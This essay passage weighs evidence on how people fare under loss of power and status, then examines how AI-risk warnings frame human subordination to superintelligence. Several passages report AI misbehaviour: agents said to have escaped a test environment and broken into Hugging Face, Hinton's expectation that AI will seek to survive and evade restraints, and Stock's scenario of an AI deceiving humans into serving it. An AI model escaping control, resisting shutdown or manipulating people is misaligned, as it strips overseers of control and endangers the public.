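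Emily Rubin, a critical-care doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, put such questions to people who had good reason to take them seriously. She and her colleagues interviewed 180 hospital patients aged 60 or over who, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette, had advanced cancer, heart failure or severe lung disease. The patients rated a series of conditions on a five-point scale from "worse than death" to "much better than death". HealthExec's *Survey asks seriously ill patients* gives the shares who rated each of these as equal to death or worse:

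- losing control of bowel and bladder: 68.9 per cent;
- needing a breathing tube to live: 67.2 per cent;
- needing care around the clock: 53.9 per cent.

More than 70 per cent thought that life in a wheelchair would be somewhat or much better than death.

Constant care is the closest of these to the pet scenario, and more than half the patients thought it no better than dying. But that figure includes patients who rated it neither better nor worse than death, who weren't saying they would choose to die. In CHIBE's *What Do Hospitalized Patients Say Would Be Worse Than Death?*, Rubin herself warns against taking the answers too literally. Most of the patients were not living with the conditions they rated. Each question also named only one problem, which encourages people to forget the rest of life. Someone asked about incontinence, for example, may picture nappies and not think about her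 husband or her books.

People who call a condition worse than death may not mean it literally, since "I'd rather die" is a common way of saying that something is dreadful. *Should We Provide Life-Sustaining Treatments to Patients with Permanent Loss of Cognitive Capacities?* notes that many people, including doctors, have called a permanent vegetative state worse than death, but warns that this may not show that they want treatment to stop.

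Catherine Auriemma, also at Pennsylvania, interviewed 29 seriously ill older people living at home about what makes some conditions seem worse than death (summarised in SAGE Palliative Medicine, 2022). The most common reasons were being a burden to loved ones and being unable to keep up human relationships. Neither has to be part of the pet scenario. A machine could look after an older woman without her relatives losing sleep or giving up careers, and without interfering in her relationships. If these are the main reasons people dread dependence, many might find it easier to depend on a machine than on a daughter. But the study was small, and it was about illness.

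### What people say once they live that way

Healthy people usually expect severe disability to be much worse than disabled people say it is. In a 1994 study, Gerhart and colleagues asked emergency doctors, nurses and technicians to imagine having a severe spinal cord injury. Only 18 per cent thought they would be glad to be alive, while 92 per cent of people who had such injuries said they were. The emergency staff were familiar with these injuries, but they mostly saw patients in the first hours and not years later.

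Even people with locked-in syndrome do not usually report despair, though they are conscious and almost completely paralysed, and often communicate only by moving their eyes. In a survey that Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues published in 2011, 47 of the 65 members of a French patients' association who rated their well-being said they were happy, and 18 said they were unhappy. Those who had been locked in for longer were more likely to be happy. Seven per cent wanted euthanasia, but 58 per cent did not want doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped. Many seem to have thought their lives worth living but not worth prolonging by every possible means, a view they could not have expressed if asked only to choose between life and death.

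Surveys like these probably make adaptation look better than it is. Only about half of the people whom Bruno and colleagues contacted replied, and the survey could not include those who had died. People may also rate their happiness by the standards of their new lives. To avoid relying on people's general impressions of their lives, Jason Riis and colleagues used electronic devices to ask 49 kidney patients on dialysis and 49 healthy people about their mood at random moments over a week. They found no clear difference in mood between the groups, though healthy people had expected dialysis to make them much less happy.

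Critics could call this contentment an adaptive preference, but that objection applies less easily to people's forecasts of how they will feel. A man who predicts that he will be miserable on dialysis can be wrong about his future mood whether or not his later contentment is a good thing.

### Where adaptation falls short

The best evidence comes from studies that follow people from before they become disabled. Richard Lucas did this in 2007 using large annual surveys in Germany and Britain. After people became disabled, their life satisfaction fell on average by between 0.4 and 1.27 standard deviations, a moderate to large drop, and recovered little over the following years. In 2008, Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee estimated a larger recovery from British data, with people regaining about half of the loss after a moderate disability and about 30 per cent after a severe one.

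These results are consistent with the reports from people with spinal injuries, because a woman can be permanently less satisfied than she was before her accident and still be very glad to be alive. The forecasts are wrong mainly because people mistake a lasting loss for an unbearable one. But averages don't show that some people never recover, including some of the 18 who told Bruno and colleagues that they were unhappy. If one in ten people did not adapt to life under machines, hundreds of millions would be unhappy.

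People can also adjust better to a loss when it is permanent. Dylan Smith and colleagues followed patients for six months after bowel surgery had left them with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste passes into a bag. Patients with permanent colostomies grew more satisfied with their lives, while those who expected surgeons to reverse the operation did not, perhaps because they were waiting for their real lives to resume. The hope of freedom that Bertrand Russell valued may therefore make subjection harder to get used to, and people who knew that machines would rule forever might adjust faster than people who expected to be rid of them.

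People can adapt to a loss without approving of it. In an earlier study, Smith and colleagues found that people whose colostomies had been reversed rated life with one as worse than current patients did. They may have remembered it inaccurately, or they may have felt free to admit what they thought of it only after it was over. Either way, a population that was content under machines might still say, after regaining power, that it would never go back.

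### Comfort without control

Most disabled people in these studies had lost abilities but still had some say over their lives. Nursing homes are a better place to study people who are safe and fed while others make their decisions. In 1976 the psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin ran an experiment at a nursing home in Connecticut. The manager told residents on one floor that they were responsible for arranging their rooms and deciding how to spend their time, and gave each of them a plant to look after. He told residents on another floor that the staff were responsible for making them happy, and nurses watered their plants.

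Three weeks later, the residents with more responsibility were happier and more active. After eighteen months, 7 of the 47 had died, compared with 13 of the 44 on the other floor. This difference in deaths made the experiment famous, but Langer and Rodin later corrected their statistics, and it could well have been chance. They also compared only two floors, so a better nurse on one floor could have affected everyone there.

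A related experiment suggests that the change to machine rule could itself do harm. Richard Schulz arranged for students to visit residents of a retirement home. Some residents chose the time and length of the visits, some knew the times in advance, some had unannounced visits, and some had none. After two months, residents who chose the visits were doing better than those whose visitors arrived unannounced, but no better than those who knew when to expect them. Predictability may therefore have helped more than control, and a reliably kind machine could provide it. But when the students stopped coming, the residents who had chosen or known the times got worse, while the others did not. Losing an arrangement they could count on may have hurt them more than never having had it. If so, the generation that handed power to machines could suffer in a way that later generations would not.

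The two experiments concerned plants, furniture and visits. They suggest that people subordinate to machines would fare better if they still controlled their daily lives, but they don't test whether people also need final authority over larger decisions.

Unemployment shows more clearly how losing standing affects people. In 1998 Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann found that unemployed German men were much less satisfied with their lives, and that lost income explained only a small part of the difference. In 2014 Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that long-term unemployed people became markedly happier when they officially retired. Retirement hardly changed their days and didn't make them richer, but they were no longer expected to have a job. Andrew Clark had earlier found in British data that unemployment also hurts less in places where more people are out of work.

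This complicates Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that people need to be needed. A man whose neighbours all go to work may feel useless in a way he would not if machines had taken everyone's jobs. It doesn't refute the claim, since pensioners still have grandchildren to collect from school and friends who rely on them. But at least part of the misery of not being needed seems to come from falling short of other people.

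### Societies that met a stronger one

Writers who expect superior beings to crush humanity often point to what has happened to whole societies, and many cite the same government study, *Proposed Studies on the Implications of Peaceful Space Activities for Human Affairs* (Michael, 1960). The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, delivered it to NASA in December 1960. Most of it is about weather satellites, communications and the space industry, but a few paragraphs near the end consider what would happen if astronomers discovered intelligent life elsewhere. The psychologist Donald Michael, who directed the study, wrote that "societies sure of their own place in the universe have disintegrated" on meeting a superior one, and that others had survived but changed.

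The full study attributes these examples to "anthropological files", but Michael's summary names no society and gives no figures. His team worked from interviews with more than 200 people, monthly conferences and reading, and he acknowledged that there had been little time for research to support the speculation. The study was meant to suggest questions for NASA to investigate, and Michael wrote that it did not try to predict what would happen. According to daviddarling.info, the questions included how people had reacted to past hoaxes, waves of UFO sightings and the 1938 radio play *The War of the Worlds*. The study left out face-to-face meetings with extraterrestrials because they would change the world too much for research on them to be worth proposing.

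The full study also repeated a speculation that scientists and engineers would be the most devastated by superior creatures, because their professions are most closely associated with mastering nature. The study gave no evidence for this, just as Alan Turing gave none for his guess about intellectuals.

Michael thought that the discovery would most likely come by radio telescope, from another solar system. Beings that far away could hardly rule people, though they could humble them. The societies that fell apart on earth had direct contact with more powerful ones. Across the Americas, smallpox and other diseases killed a large part of many populations, and Europeans then took much of the survivors' land and forced many of them to work. We can't tell from such a case how merely knowing about European ships and guns would have affected people.

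Britain after the Second World War is closer to a case of losing rank and nothing else. Within about twenty years of the war, it had given up most of the largest empire in history and was no longer a leading power. Its people grew richer and kept governing themselves, and in surveys since the 1970s most of them have said they are satisfied with their lives. Some Britons still mourn the empire, but few seem to have found life without it unbearable. The comparison probably understates how much losing status to machines could hurt people, since most Britons' sense of their own worth never depended much on the empire.

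### Self-government in British Columbia

*Cultural Continuity as a Hedge Against Suicide in Canada's First Nations*, a 1998 paper by the psychologists Michael Chandler and Christopher Lalonde, compared communities that had lost power to the same conqueror and had since regained different amounts of it. These were the First Nations of British Columbia, Indigenous peoples whom the Canadian government recognises as about 200 communities, called bands. Over five years, the suicide rate among people aged 15 to 24 was 108.4 per 100,000 a year for First Nations people and 24.0 for everyone of that age in the province.

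They then checked each band for six things they took as signs of a community rebuilding its culture. The rates below are annual deaths per 100,000 young people.

| The community had | Rate if yes | Rate if no |
|---|---|---|
| Self-government | 18.2 | 121.0 |
| Most pupils in schools run by the band | 71.1 | 116.2 |
| Early legal claims to its traditional land | 86.8 | 147.3 |
| Some control of health services | 89.0 | 125.1 |
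| Control of police and fire services | 99.0 | 123.7 |
| A building for cultural use | 99.4 | 128.7 |

Communities with none of the six had a rate of 137.5, and those with all six had no youth suicides at all.

The difference for self-government is large but based on few deaths. Only 2,201 of the 17,902 young people lived in self-governing communities, so a rate of 18.2 means about two deaths in five years. There would have been about thirteen at the rate found elsewhere. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, though two more deaths would have doubled the rate.

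Chandler and Lalonde also stressed that 111 of 196 bands had no youth suicides, but this is much weaker evidence than it sounds. There were 97 deaths, so even if every young person had faced the same risk, around 60 per cent of bands would have had none by chance. In a later chapter, *Cultural Continuity as a Moderator of Suicide Risk*, they reported that about 90 per cent of youth suicides between 1993 and 2000 occurred in 12 per cent of the bands, which would be a real concentration. The earlier period can't have been similar, although they suggested it was, because the 97 deaths then were spread over 85 bands.

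The later research repeated the main finding that all six signs were associated with lower rates, and it found the same for two new signs, control of child services and a majority of women on the band council. Poverty explained little of the difference between communities, but nearly all of them were poor and the measures were rough.

The effect of self-government itself is harder to determine. Nearly all the self-governing communities also had at least five of the other signs, so nobody can separate its effect from that of the schools and clinics. Communities already doing well may also find it easier to win self-government. Chandler and Lalonde accepted that the link might not be causal and that a third factor might explain both.

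They may also have been measuring autonomy rather than culture. *Cultural continuity, traditional Indigenous language, and diabetes in Alberta First Nations* points out that several of their signs look more like local autonomy or self-determination. The figures fit that reading, since self-government went with the largest difference and cultural buildings with one of the smallest, though a building is a crude measure of a culture. The autonomy reading is also more relevant to whether power matters to people apart from comfort.

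These communities had suffered far more than a loss of power. Chandler and Lalonde describe how Canadian governments criminalised their religions, forbade their languages and took away their right to raise their own children. *Is Suicide a Water Justice Issue?* lists low income, poor education and racial discrimination among the risks for First Nations people today, and investigates whether a lack of safe drinking water is another. A kind machine would do none of this, so the high overall suicide rate is very weak evidence about life under one. This history does show why people distrust rulers who promise to be kind. Canadian law treated First Nations people as wards of the state, and officials often described their actions as care.

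The differences between communities are more relevant, because all of them had lived under the same government. Self-governing bands ran their schools and settled many of their own affairs, but Canada kept final power and remained far stronger than they were. If self-government did protect their young people, it did so without independence. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes that humans could live well under machines that let them manage their own towns. Robert Sparrow would add, however, that a band can take the Canadian government to court and sometimes win.

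### The Crow

To explain their results, Chandler and Lalonde argued that young people look after themselves because they expect to be the person who lives their future, and that this is harder to believe when the culture that shaped their idea of the future has broken down. They had earlier interviewed teenagers in a psychiatric hospital about how someone can change and still be the same person. About 85 per cent of those who were actively suicidal could not explain how they remained the same person, while the other patients could. The interviews can't show whether the despair or the broken sense of self came first.

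In *Radical Hope* (2006), the philosopher Jonathan Lear explored a similar breakdown in a whole people, the Crow, who lived on the northern plains of what is now the United States. The book begins with a remark by Plenty Coups, a Crow chief who told his life story in old age to a white writer, Frank Linderman, but would say little about the decades after the Crow moved to a reservation in the 1880s. Plenty Coups said that when the buffalo went away, his people's hearts fell to the ground and they could not lift them up again, and that "after this nothing happened."

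Much did happen to him, since he farmed, kept a store and travelled to Washington to defend Crow land. Grief is the obvious explanation for his remark, but Lear asked what it would mean if it were literally true. A Crow warrior could win honour by planting a decorated stick in the ground during battle and refusing to retreat from it. After the United States ended war between the tribes, a man could still plant the stick, but nothing he did with it would count as that act. Even cooking a meal, once part of preparing for a hunt or a fight, was now only a way of staying alive. Lear thought the Crow had lost the ideas by which they judged whether a life was going well, which is different from failing to live up to those ideas. Pretty Shield, a Crow medicine woman, told Linderman that she was trying to live a life she did not understand.

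Lear acknowledged that he was describing what Plenty Coups might have meant, from a few words that had passed through interpreters and another man's book. The Crow had also lost most of their land, and many of them had died of disease. They had mostly fought beside the United States army, so defeat in war explains less of what happened to them than it does for some of their neighbours. But hunger and dispossession could be enough on their own to break people's hearts.

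Still, Lear describes a harm that good treatment would not prevent. Machines could feed everyone and still leave a person unable to do the one thing she had lived for. How many people this would affect depends on what they live for. A physicist who wants to discover something no person or machine has understood, or a politician who wants to shape her country's future, could find that her ambition no longer made sense. Someone who mainly wants to be a good friend could carry on much as before. Crow ideals of courage depended unusually heavily on fighting and hunting, and most people alive today would keep more of what they live for.

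Lear saw hope in the story. As a boy, Plenty Coups had dreamed that the buffalo disappeared and that a storm flattened a forest, leaving only the tree of the chickadee, a small bird that listens and learns from others. The elders took the dream to mean that white people would take over the plains, and that the Crow should learn from them to survive. Lear called the resulting attitude radical hope, hope for a good life that people do not yet have the ideas to describe. It helped Plenty Coups lead his people through the change, and the Crow kept part of their land.

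The chickadee's method of listening to and learning from others worked because white Americans had no more than human abilities. Plenty Coups urged young Crow to get an education, telling them that it would make them the white man's equals and that without it they would be his victims. They could learn English, study the law and argue with Congress in its own terms. People under a superintelligence could listen just as carefully, but education would not make them its equals.

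## How warnings about AI present the loss of human status

People who warn the public about superintelligence have to decide which loss to describe. They can say that everyone may die, that humans may lose control of the machines, or that humans may end up like other animals, living or dying as a stronger species prefers. All three could be true of the same future, but they lead listeners to picture it differently and suit different calls to action.

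Campaigners talk mostly about extinction. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and hundreds of researchers and executives signed it. Yudkowsky and Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a panel at a San Francisco Bay Area gathering on how to talk to ordinary people about AI catastrophe. These campaigners warn of a future in which no humans are left to be subordinate to machines, and they make the simple request that nobody build the AI that could cause it.

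Warnings about loss of control are harder to interpret. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, who expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without much better ways of aligning it with human aims. If that happens, he wrote, "most people could die". Listeners will probably remember the deaths, though he presents them only as a possible result of human subordination. Listeners can also misread numerical estimates. Axios points out that researchers may use a 10 per cent chance of doom as shorthand for great uncertainty, whereas almost nobody would board a plane with those odds.

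"Losing control" is also vague. An engineer may mean that nobody can switch a system off. A nurse who never had any say over her hospital's software may hear a complaint about employers and technology companies. People who give this warning usually then ask for rules that keep humans able to intervene, such as safety tests and emergency shutdowns. The nurse might support those rules for her own reasons.

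Warnings about AI rarely focus on the loss of human status. According to *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), Gilardi and colleagues proposed four narratives in AI news: existential risk, immediate risks to society, a balance of risks, and effective accelerationism, which holds that people should develop technology as fast as possible. A journalist could mention humans losing their status in any of these narratives, but none of them is mainly about it.

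### Which animal?

Nate Soares has used the comparison with animals to warn of human extinction. *What If AI Treats Us Like We Treat Animals?*, published in October 2026 by the American animal-rights group Rise for Animals, quotes a television interview in which he described AI "treating humans like we treat any other animal". In his account, machines gather power, use up resources and make the world unlivable for people, without any hatred. One of the interviewers compared this with finding an ant in her kitchen and putting down poison without a second thought because she doesn't want ants there.

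In Soares's warning, humans have the status of pests or wildlife, and their low rank matters because it gets them killed. But people treat dogs, pigs and ants very differently, so a listener who hears "like animals" and thinks of her own dog may take him to mean nearly the opposite. The remarks about pets and dogs attributed to Minsky and Shannon can be misunderstood in the same way when someone quotes them as warnings of extinction.

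Rise for Animals draws a different lesson from the comparison. It argues that AI learns from human writing that it is acceptable to exploit less intelligent beings, and that humans might therefore be farmed, which it suggests could be more frightening than extinction. It asks readers to stop exploiting animals. But the machines Soares describes have no use for people, and so no reason to farm them. The idea that treating animals better would make AI kinder is also conjecture. Soares thinks nobody yet knows how to make AI care about people at all, and AI already learns from a great deal of writing by people who love animals.

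### Mothers and babies

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist who helped develop the neural networks behind modern AI, presents dependence on machines as something to aim for. In August 2025 he told an industry conference that companies were wrong to try to keep humans "dominant" and AI "submissive", because much cleverer systems would find ways around any restraint. Egan reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* that Hinton compared this to an adult bribing a three-year-old with candy. He wanted developers to give AI "maternal instincts" so that it would still care about people after it became more powerful than them.

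Hinton's reason was that a baby's control over its mother is the only example we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies," he said, according to Fortune (2025). BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* reports that he said at another conference, in Toronto, that AIs should care more about people than about themselves.

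A baby controls its mother only in the limited sense that she comes when it cries, because instinct and social pressure make her care. The baby couldn't stop her from walking away, so by Philip Pettit's standard she still dominates it. The image also shares a weakness with Morgan Luck's comparison with parents, since other adults can check a mother and childhood ends.

Hinton knows that he is describing dependence, but he thinks the alternative is worse. He has put the chance that AI wipes out humans at 10 to 20 per cent, and he expects any clever AI to try to stay alive and gain more control. He therefore calls maternal care "the only good outcome", although he admits he doesn't know how engineers would produce it. He expects most machines with a maternal instinct to keep it, because a mother who didn't want her children to die wouldn't want to lose that instinct. He is mainly asking researchers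 to work on the problem, and most other listeners could do little about it.

Fei-Fei Li, another leading AI researcher and a longtime friend of Hinton's, objected at the same conference that no human should ever let go of their dignity. She appealed directly to human standing by calling for AI that preserves "human dignity and human agency". But she also called AI a tool, and Hinton argues that a superintelligence won't remain one, so they disagree at least as much about whether humans can stay in charge as about dignity. If Hinton is right, people can't simply choose to stay in charge of a superintelligence, though they have no reason to accept the position of babies if AI remains a tool.

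Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim head, suggested that humans and AI should form collaborative relationships. That sounds more dignified than humans being looked after like children, but someone would still have to decide what happens when humans and AI disagree.

### Useful servants

The biophysicist Gregory Stock uses the idea of human subordination to argue against AI doomsday. In *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, an extract from his 2026 book, he argues that a superintelligence would have no need to get rid of humans because they are so useful to it. He imagines a "not-so-bright" AI planning to make humans its minions while letting them believe that it serves them. It would have them build power stations, make chips, mine rare earths and carry phones everywhere, all of which, he points out, people already do.

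Stock also argues that humans and machines would have little to fight over, because humans need the thin, wet layer at the surface of the earth, while machines do best somewhere cold and dry, such as space. In his view, Earth has almost no advantage for AI except that humans live there and dig up materials.

This reassurance holds only while machines need human labour. Later in the same extract, Stock describes how a hostile superintelligence could exterminate people by waiting a century while they built robots to do everything humans now do, then turning itself off and leaving them helpless in the dark. He offers this as an extreme case, but people could build the same robots under a machine with no hostile plan. People would then be much less useful as servants, a problem Samuel Butler had already recognised in 1863.

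Stock lists precautions that researchers proposed in 2023, such as isolating AI systems during development and not letting them write code. He thinks these "will obviously never happen". A reader who accepts his claims that the machines will probably keep people and that nobody could restrain the machines has no reason to campaign for anything.

### What changes people's minds

No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of warning people that humans could lose their status. Researchers have tested extinction warnings, humanlike descriptions of AI and messages about everyday harms, and their results give some idea of how a warning about status might work.

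Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a talk by Soares at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes about the case that AI could cause extinction. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares were able to match the before and after surveys of 89 of them.

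Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. People who had heard less about the subject changed their minds more.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
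|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The rise in the median answer from 50 to 70 per cent makes the event look more persuasive than it was. Participants chose among seven ranges, so a few people moving up one range could shift the median by 20 points. Sixty-one per cent of all participants didn't change their answer. The fall among experts came from only two people.

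The design has other weaknesses. Participants had chosen to attend a talk about the end of humanity, and their average estimate before the talk was three times the 16.2 per cent average in a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk. Although the survey was anonymous, some participants may have raised their estimates because they had just spent an hour with Soares, who was also one of the researchers.

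Kestin and Soares adapted their question from the 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in that survey, according to Scientific American. He objected that many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who already believed in existential risk. This may have inflated the answers at Harvard, but participants saw the same wording both times, so it doesn't easily explain the increase. The larger problem is that the question, like the one put to researchers, combines death with disempowerment, so someone who raised her estimate by 20 points may have come to think either one more likely.

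In a pilot that Wilson described on LessWrong, people read about catastrophic risks from AI for an average of three minutes, and 79 per cent then said they were more concerned. This is weaker evidence than the Harvard study because people had to judge their own change of mind and could easily guess what answer the writer hoped for.

### Does humanlike language matter?

Mother, master and owner are human roles, so describing AI in these terms might make it seem more like a person and change how people judge it. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested a milder version of this idea with 815 Americans. Most participants read seven or eight pages about either large language models or the systems that recommend films and products. Half of these texts used humanlike language, such as "how they think and make the decisions they do".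 The others used phrases like "the mechanisms behind them".

The wording made little or no difference. When Hou and colleagues combined the results for the two technologies, 12 of their 13 measures favoured no effect, and the other was inconclusive. Participants were no more likely to fear losing control of AI after reading that it thinks and decides. But none of them read that AI would be their mother or their owner, so the experiment can't rule out an effect from those descriptions.

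Another 97 participants read articles about catastrophic risks, including a comparison with nuclear weapons. Afterward, they saw AI's effect on society as less positive and had less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which showed that the data were about 37 times more likely if confidence in testing had changed than if it had not, and over 147,000 times more likely if views of AI's effect on society had changed. The evidence for a change in fear of losing control was inconclusive. Participants answered different questions about control before and after reading, which makes a small change hard to detect.

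A text about catastrophe can make people think worse of AI without clearly making them more afraid of losing power to it. A campaigner concerned specifically with subordination probably has to discuss it directly.

### Extinction against everyday harms

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Jobs scored highest, followed by children, and existential risk came last. People aged 18 to 24 favored existential risk more than other age groups did, but it still ranked fourth among them.

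This method ranks messages against one another, so a message could come last and still persuade many people. Three messages is a small sample for a whole theme. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the score for mental health, and other messages about extinction might have done better. The survey took place in October 2025, before much of the news that has since made AI catastrophe seem less far-fetched.

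Trippenbach and colleagues did not test a message about loss of control or human standing, but they describe earlier focus groups in which people who worried about their jobs often talked about respect and being replaceable. If messages about jobs appeal to people partly because their dignity is wounded, a warning about human status might have some of the same appeal. This is conjecture, and workers who want respect from their employers may not care whether humans are the most intelligent species.

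Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) provides the strongest hint that human standing might matter. In July and August 2026 the firm held focus groups in which conservatives and liberals rated messages on AI risk. The claim that AI makes people dumber did poorly in the first round because AI users didn't think it had made *them* dumber. In the second round the firm replaced it with "AI is dehumanizing", which scored much better, slightly more so among liberals. But the firm gives no sample size or scores, and it also changed the rest of the script between rounds. "Dehumanizing" can also describe a chatbot answering the phone at a bank, which has little to do with rule by machines.

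In the first round, participants found catastrophic risks implausible, and warnings from the heads of AI companies had little effect on conservatives. In the second, Engagious told participants about a recent incident in which OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most had not heard of it, and many were horrified. The firm concluded that people needed an example of real harm before they would take future catastrophes seriously. If this is right, warning people that they could become the pets of machines may work badly until something similar happens.

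*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi in which warnings about extinction increased people's concern about catastrophe without reducing their concern about the harm AI does now. This is evidence against some critics' worry that such warnings distract the public from current harms, though politicians and funders might still get distracted.

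*How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* raises a different objection, that some groups survey the public to find whatever messages will turn people against AI. The letter is hostile to the movement but concedes that people who sincerely fear extinction are being honest. It is fine to test which of several true warnings people understand best. But someone who expects machines to kill everyone shouldn't warn people that they will become pets just because focus groups respond better to that message.

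### An experiment on status

To isolate the appeal to status, researchers could randomly assign people to read one of six texts of equal length. One would be a neutral article about AI. The others would come from the same speaker, give the same probability and make the same request, such as support for a ban on superintelligence, but describe different futures:

- all humans die;
- humans live comfortably under far cleverer machines that hold final power;
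- the same future, with a comparison to pets;
- humans live comfortably and keep final power over far cleverer machines;
- humans live comfortably and keep final power over machines about as clever as they are.

Comparing people's reactions to the two futures in which humans keep control would show how much they mind being surpassed. Comparing their reactions to being ruled by cleverer machines and to controlling those machines would show how much they mind losing power. Comparing their reactions to the two versions of machine rule would show what likening humans to pets adds.

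Researchers should ask people separately how likely they think this future is, how bad it would be, and whether anyone can prevent it. They should also give participants a chance to act, for example by writing to a politician or donating part of their payment, and contact them again a month later. If 10 per cent of people wrote after reading one text and 15 per cent after another, the study would need about 700 readers of each text for a good chance of detecting the difference, or 4,200 in all.

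### Vivid, comic or comforting

The main argument for warning that humans could become like pets is that people can picture it. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that extinction messages fail partly because people avoid reminders of death and partly because nobody has experienced anything like an AI takeover. By that reasoning, a warning about pets should work better, because it doesn't involve death and most people are familiar with dogs. Rethink Priorities offers a similar guess about why worry about AI is more closely associated with expecting general harm than with expecting extinction. It suggests that job losses are easier to imagine and that people may feel more able to do something about them. But Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that their explanation applies to AI, and nobody seems to have tested whether comparisons with animals improve understanding.

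The image may also sound silly. Harrison Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, covered Hinton's proposal under the label "Mommy Issues", while Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reported it without the joke. One headline doesn't show how readers reacted. In the focus groups, people mentioned *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and even *Maximum Overdrive*, a film about murderous trucks, but many were still horrified. So a resemblance to science fiction needn't stop people from taking a warning seriously, at least when they have just heard about a real incident. Warnings about becoming a robot's pet may be harder to take seriously than warnings about becoming its victim, but this is a guess.

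A more serious worry is that the image of humans as pets could reassure people. A man who thinks AI might kill his children may be relieved when an expert talks about machines keeping them as pets. He might then support a ban less strongly, even if he finds the idea disgusting. No study has measured this effect, although Stock's article shows that a writer can use subordination to comfort people.

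Some people may reject talk of extinction but accept that machines could come to rule. When Rethink Priorities studied why people disagreed with the 2023 statement on extinction, 23.4 per cent rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, though some of them agreed that it might pose other risks. Only 8.8 per cent said that AI would remain under human control. People may not have mentioned every reason, so these figures can't show how many would find subordination believable.

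Critics can also attribute warnings about status to the speaker's hurt pride. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the arguments people make about AI risk, includes one speaker who thinks talk of existential risk reflects male status anxiety. Even if that were true of some campaigners, it wouldn't make their warnings false. This explanation also fits poorly with public opinion. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll, men were about one and a half times as likely as women to oppose a pause in AI research, and women were more likely to want regulation.

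### Fatalism

At worst, a warning could convince people of the danger and leave them feeling that nothing can stop it. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) gives examples of people who may have reacted this way. One user was "genuinely terrified" after listening to experts discuss AI risk. The thought of systems "infinitely times better than humans" made this person question their own existence and panic about dying young. Others imagined that humans would either die out or be completely dominated by technology.

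These posts show that warnings can frighten some people badly, and in one case the machines' superiority seems to have been part of the reason. People who post about their fears are not typical, so the posts can't show how common such reactions are. Terror also differs from fatalism, since a terrified person may go on to campaign.

The experiments offer only indirect, mixed evidence on whether warnings make people hopeless. In the Harvard experiment, the share of participants who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 per cent, even as participants came to think catastrophe more likely. People who had completely given up would have little reason to call it a priority. However, readers in Hou and colleagues' experiment lost confidence that testing could make AI safe. They may have concluded that nothing would work, or that governments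 need something stronger than tests. Neither study measured hopelessness or tracked what people did afterwards.

Research on other dangers suggests that warnings work better when they also tell people what they can do. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 248 samples of people who had received frightening messages, many of them about health. The messages were moderately effective on average, more effective when they included such advice, and not found to backfire under any conditions. These results may be too optimistic a guide to warnings about AI, because an individual can quit smoking but can't stop a company from building a superintelligence.

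It also suggests that images of subordination needn't cause fatalism by themselves. Soares tells people that machines could treat them like animals but that governments can still prevent it, while Stock tells them that they already serve the machines and that no one will ever take precautions. If Stock's readers become more fatalistic than Soares's listeners, the most likely reason is that Stock told them resistance was hopeless. Hinton gives researchers the task of building a maternal instinct into AI, but a bus driver who believes him can't do that. She would need a different task, such as asking her representative to delay superintelligence until someone can.
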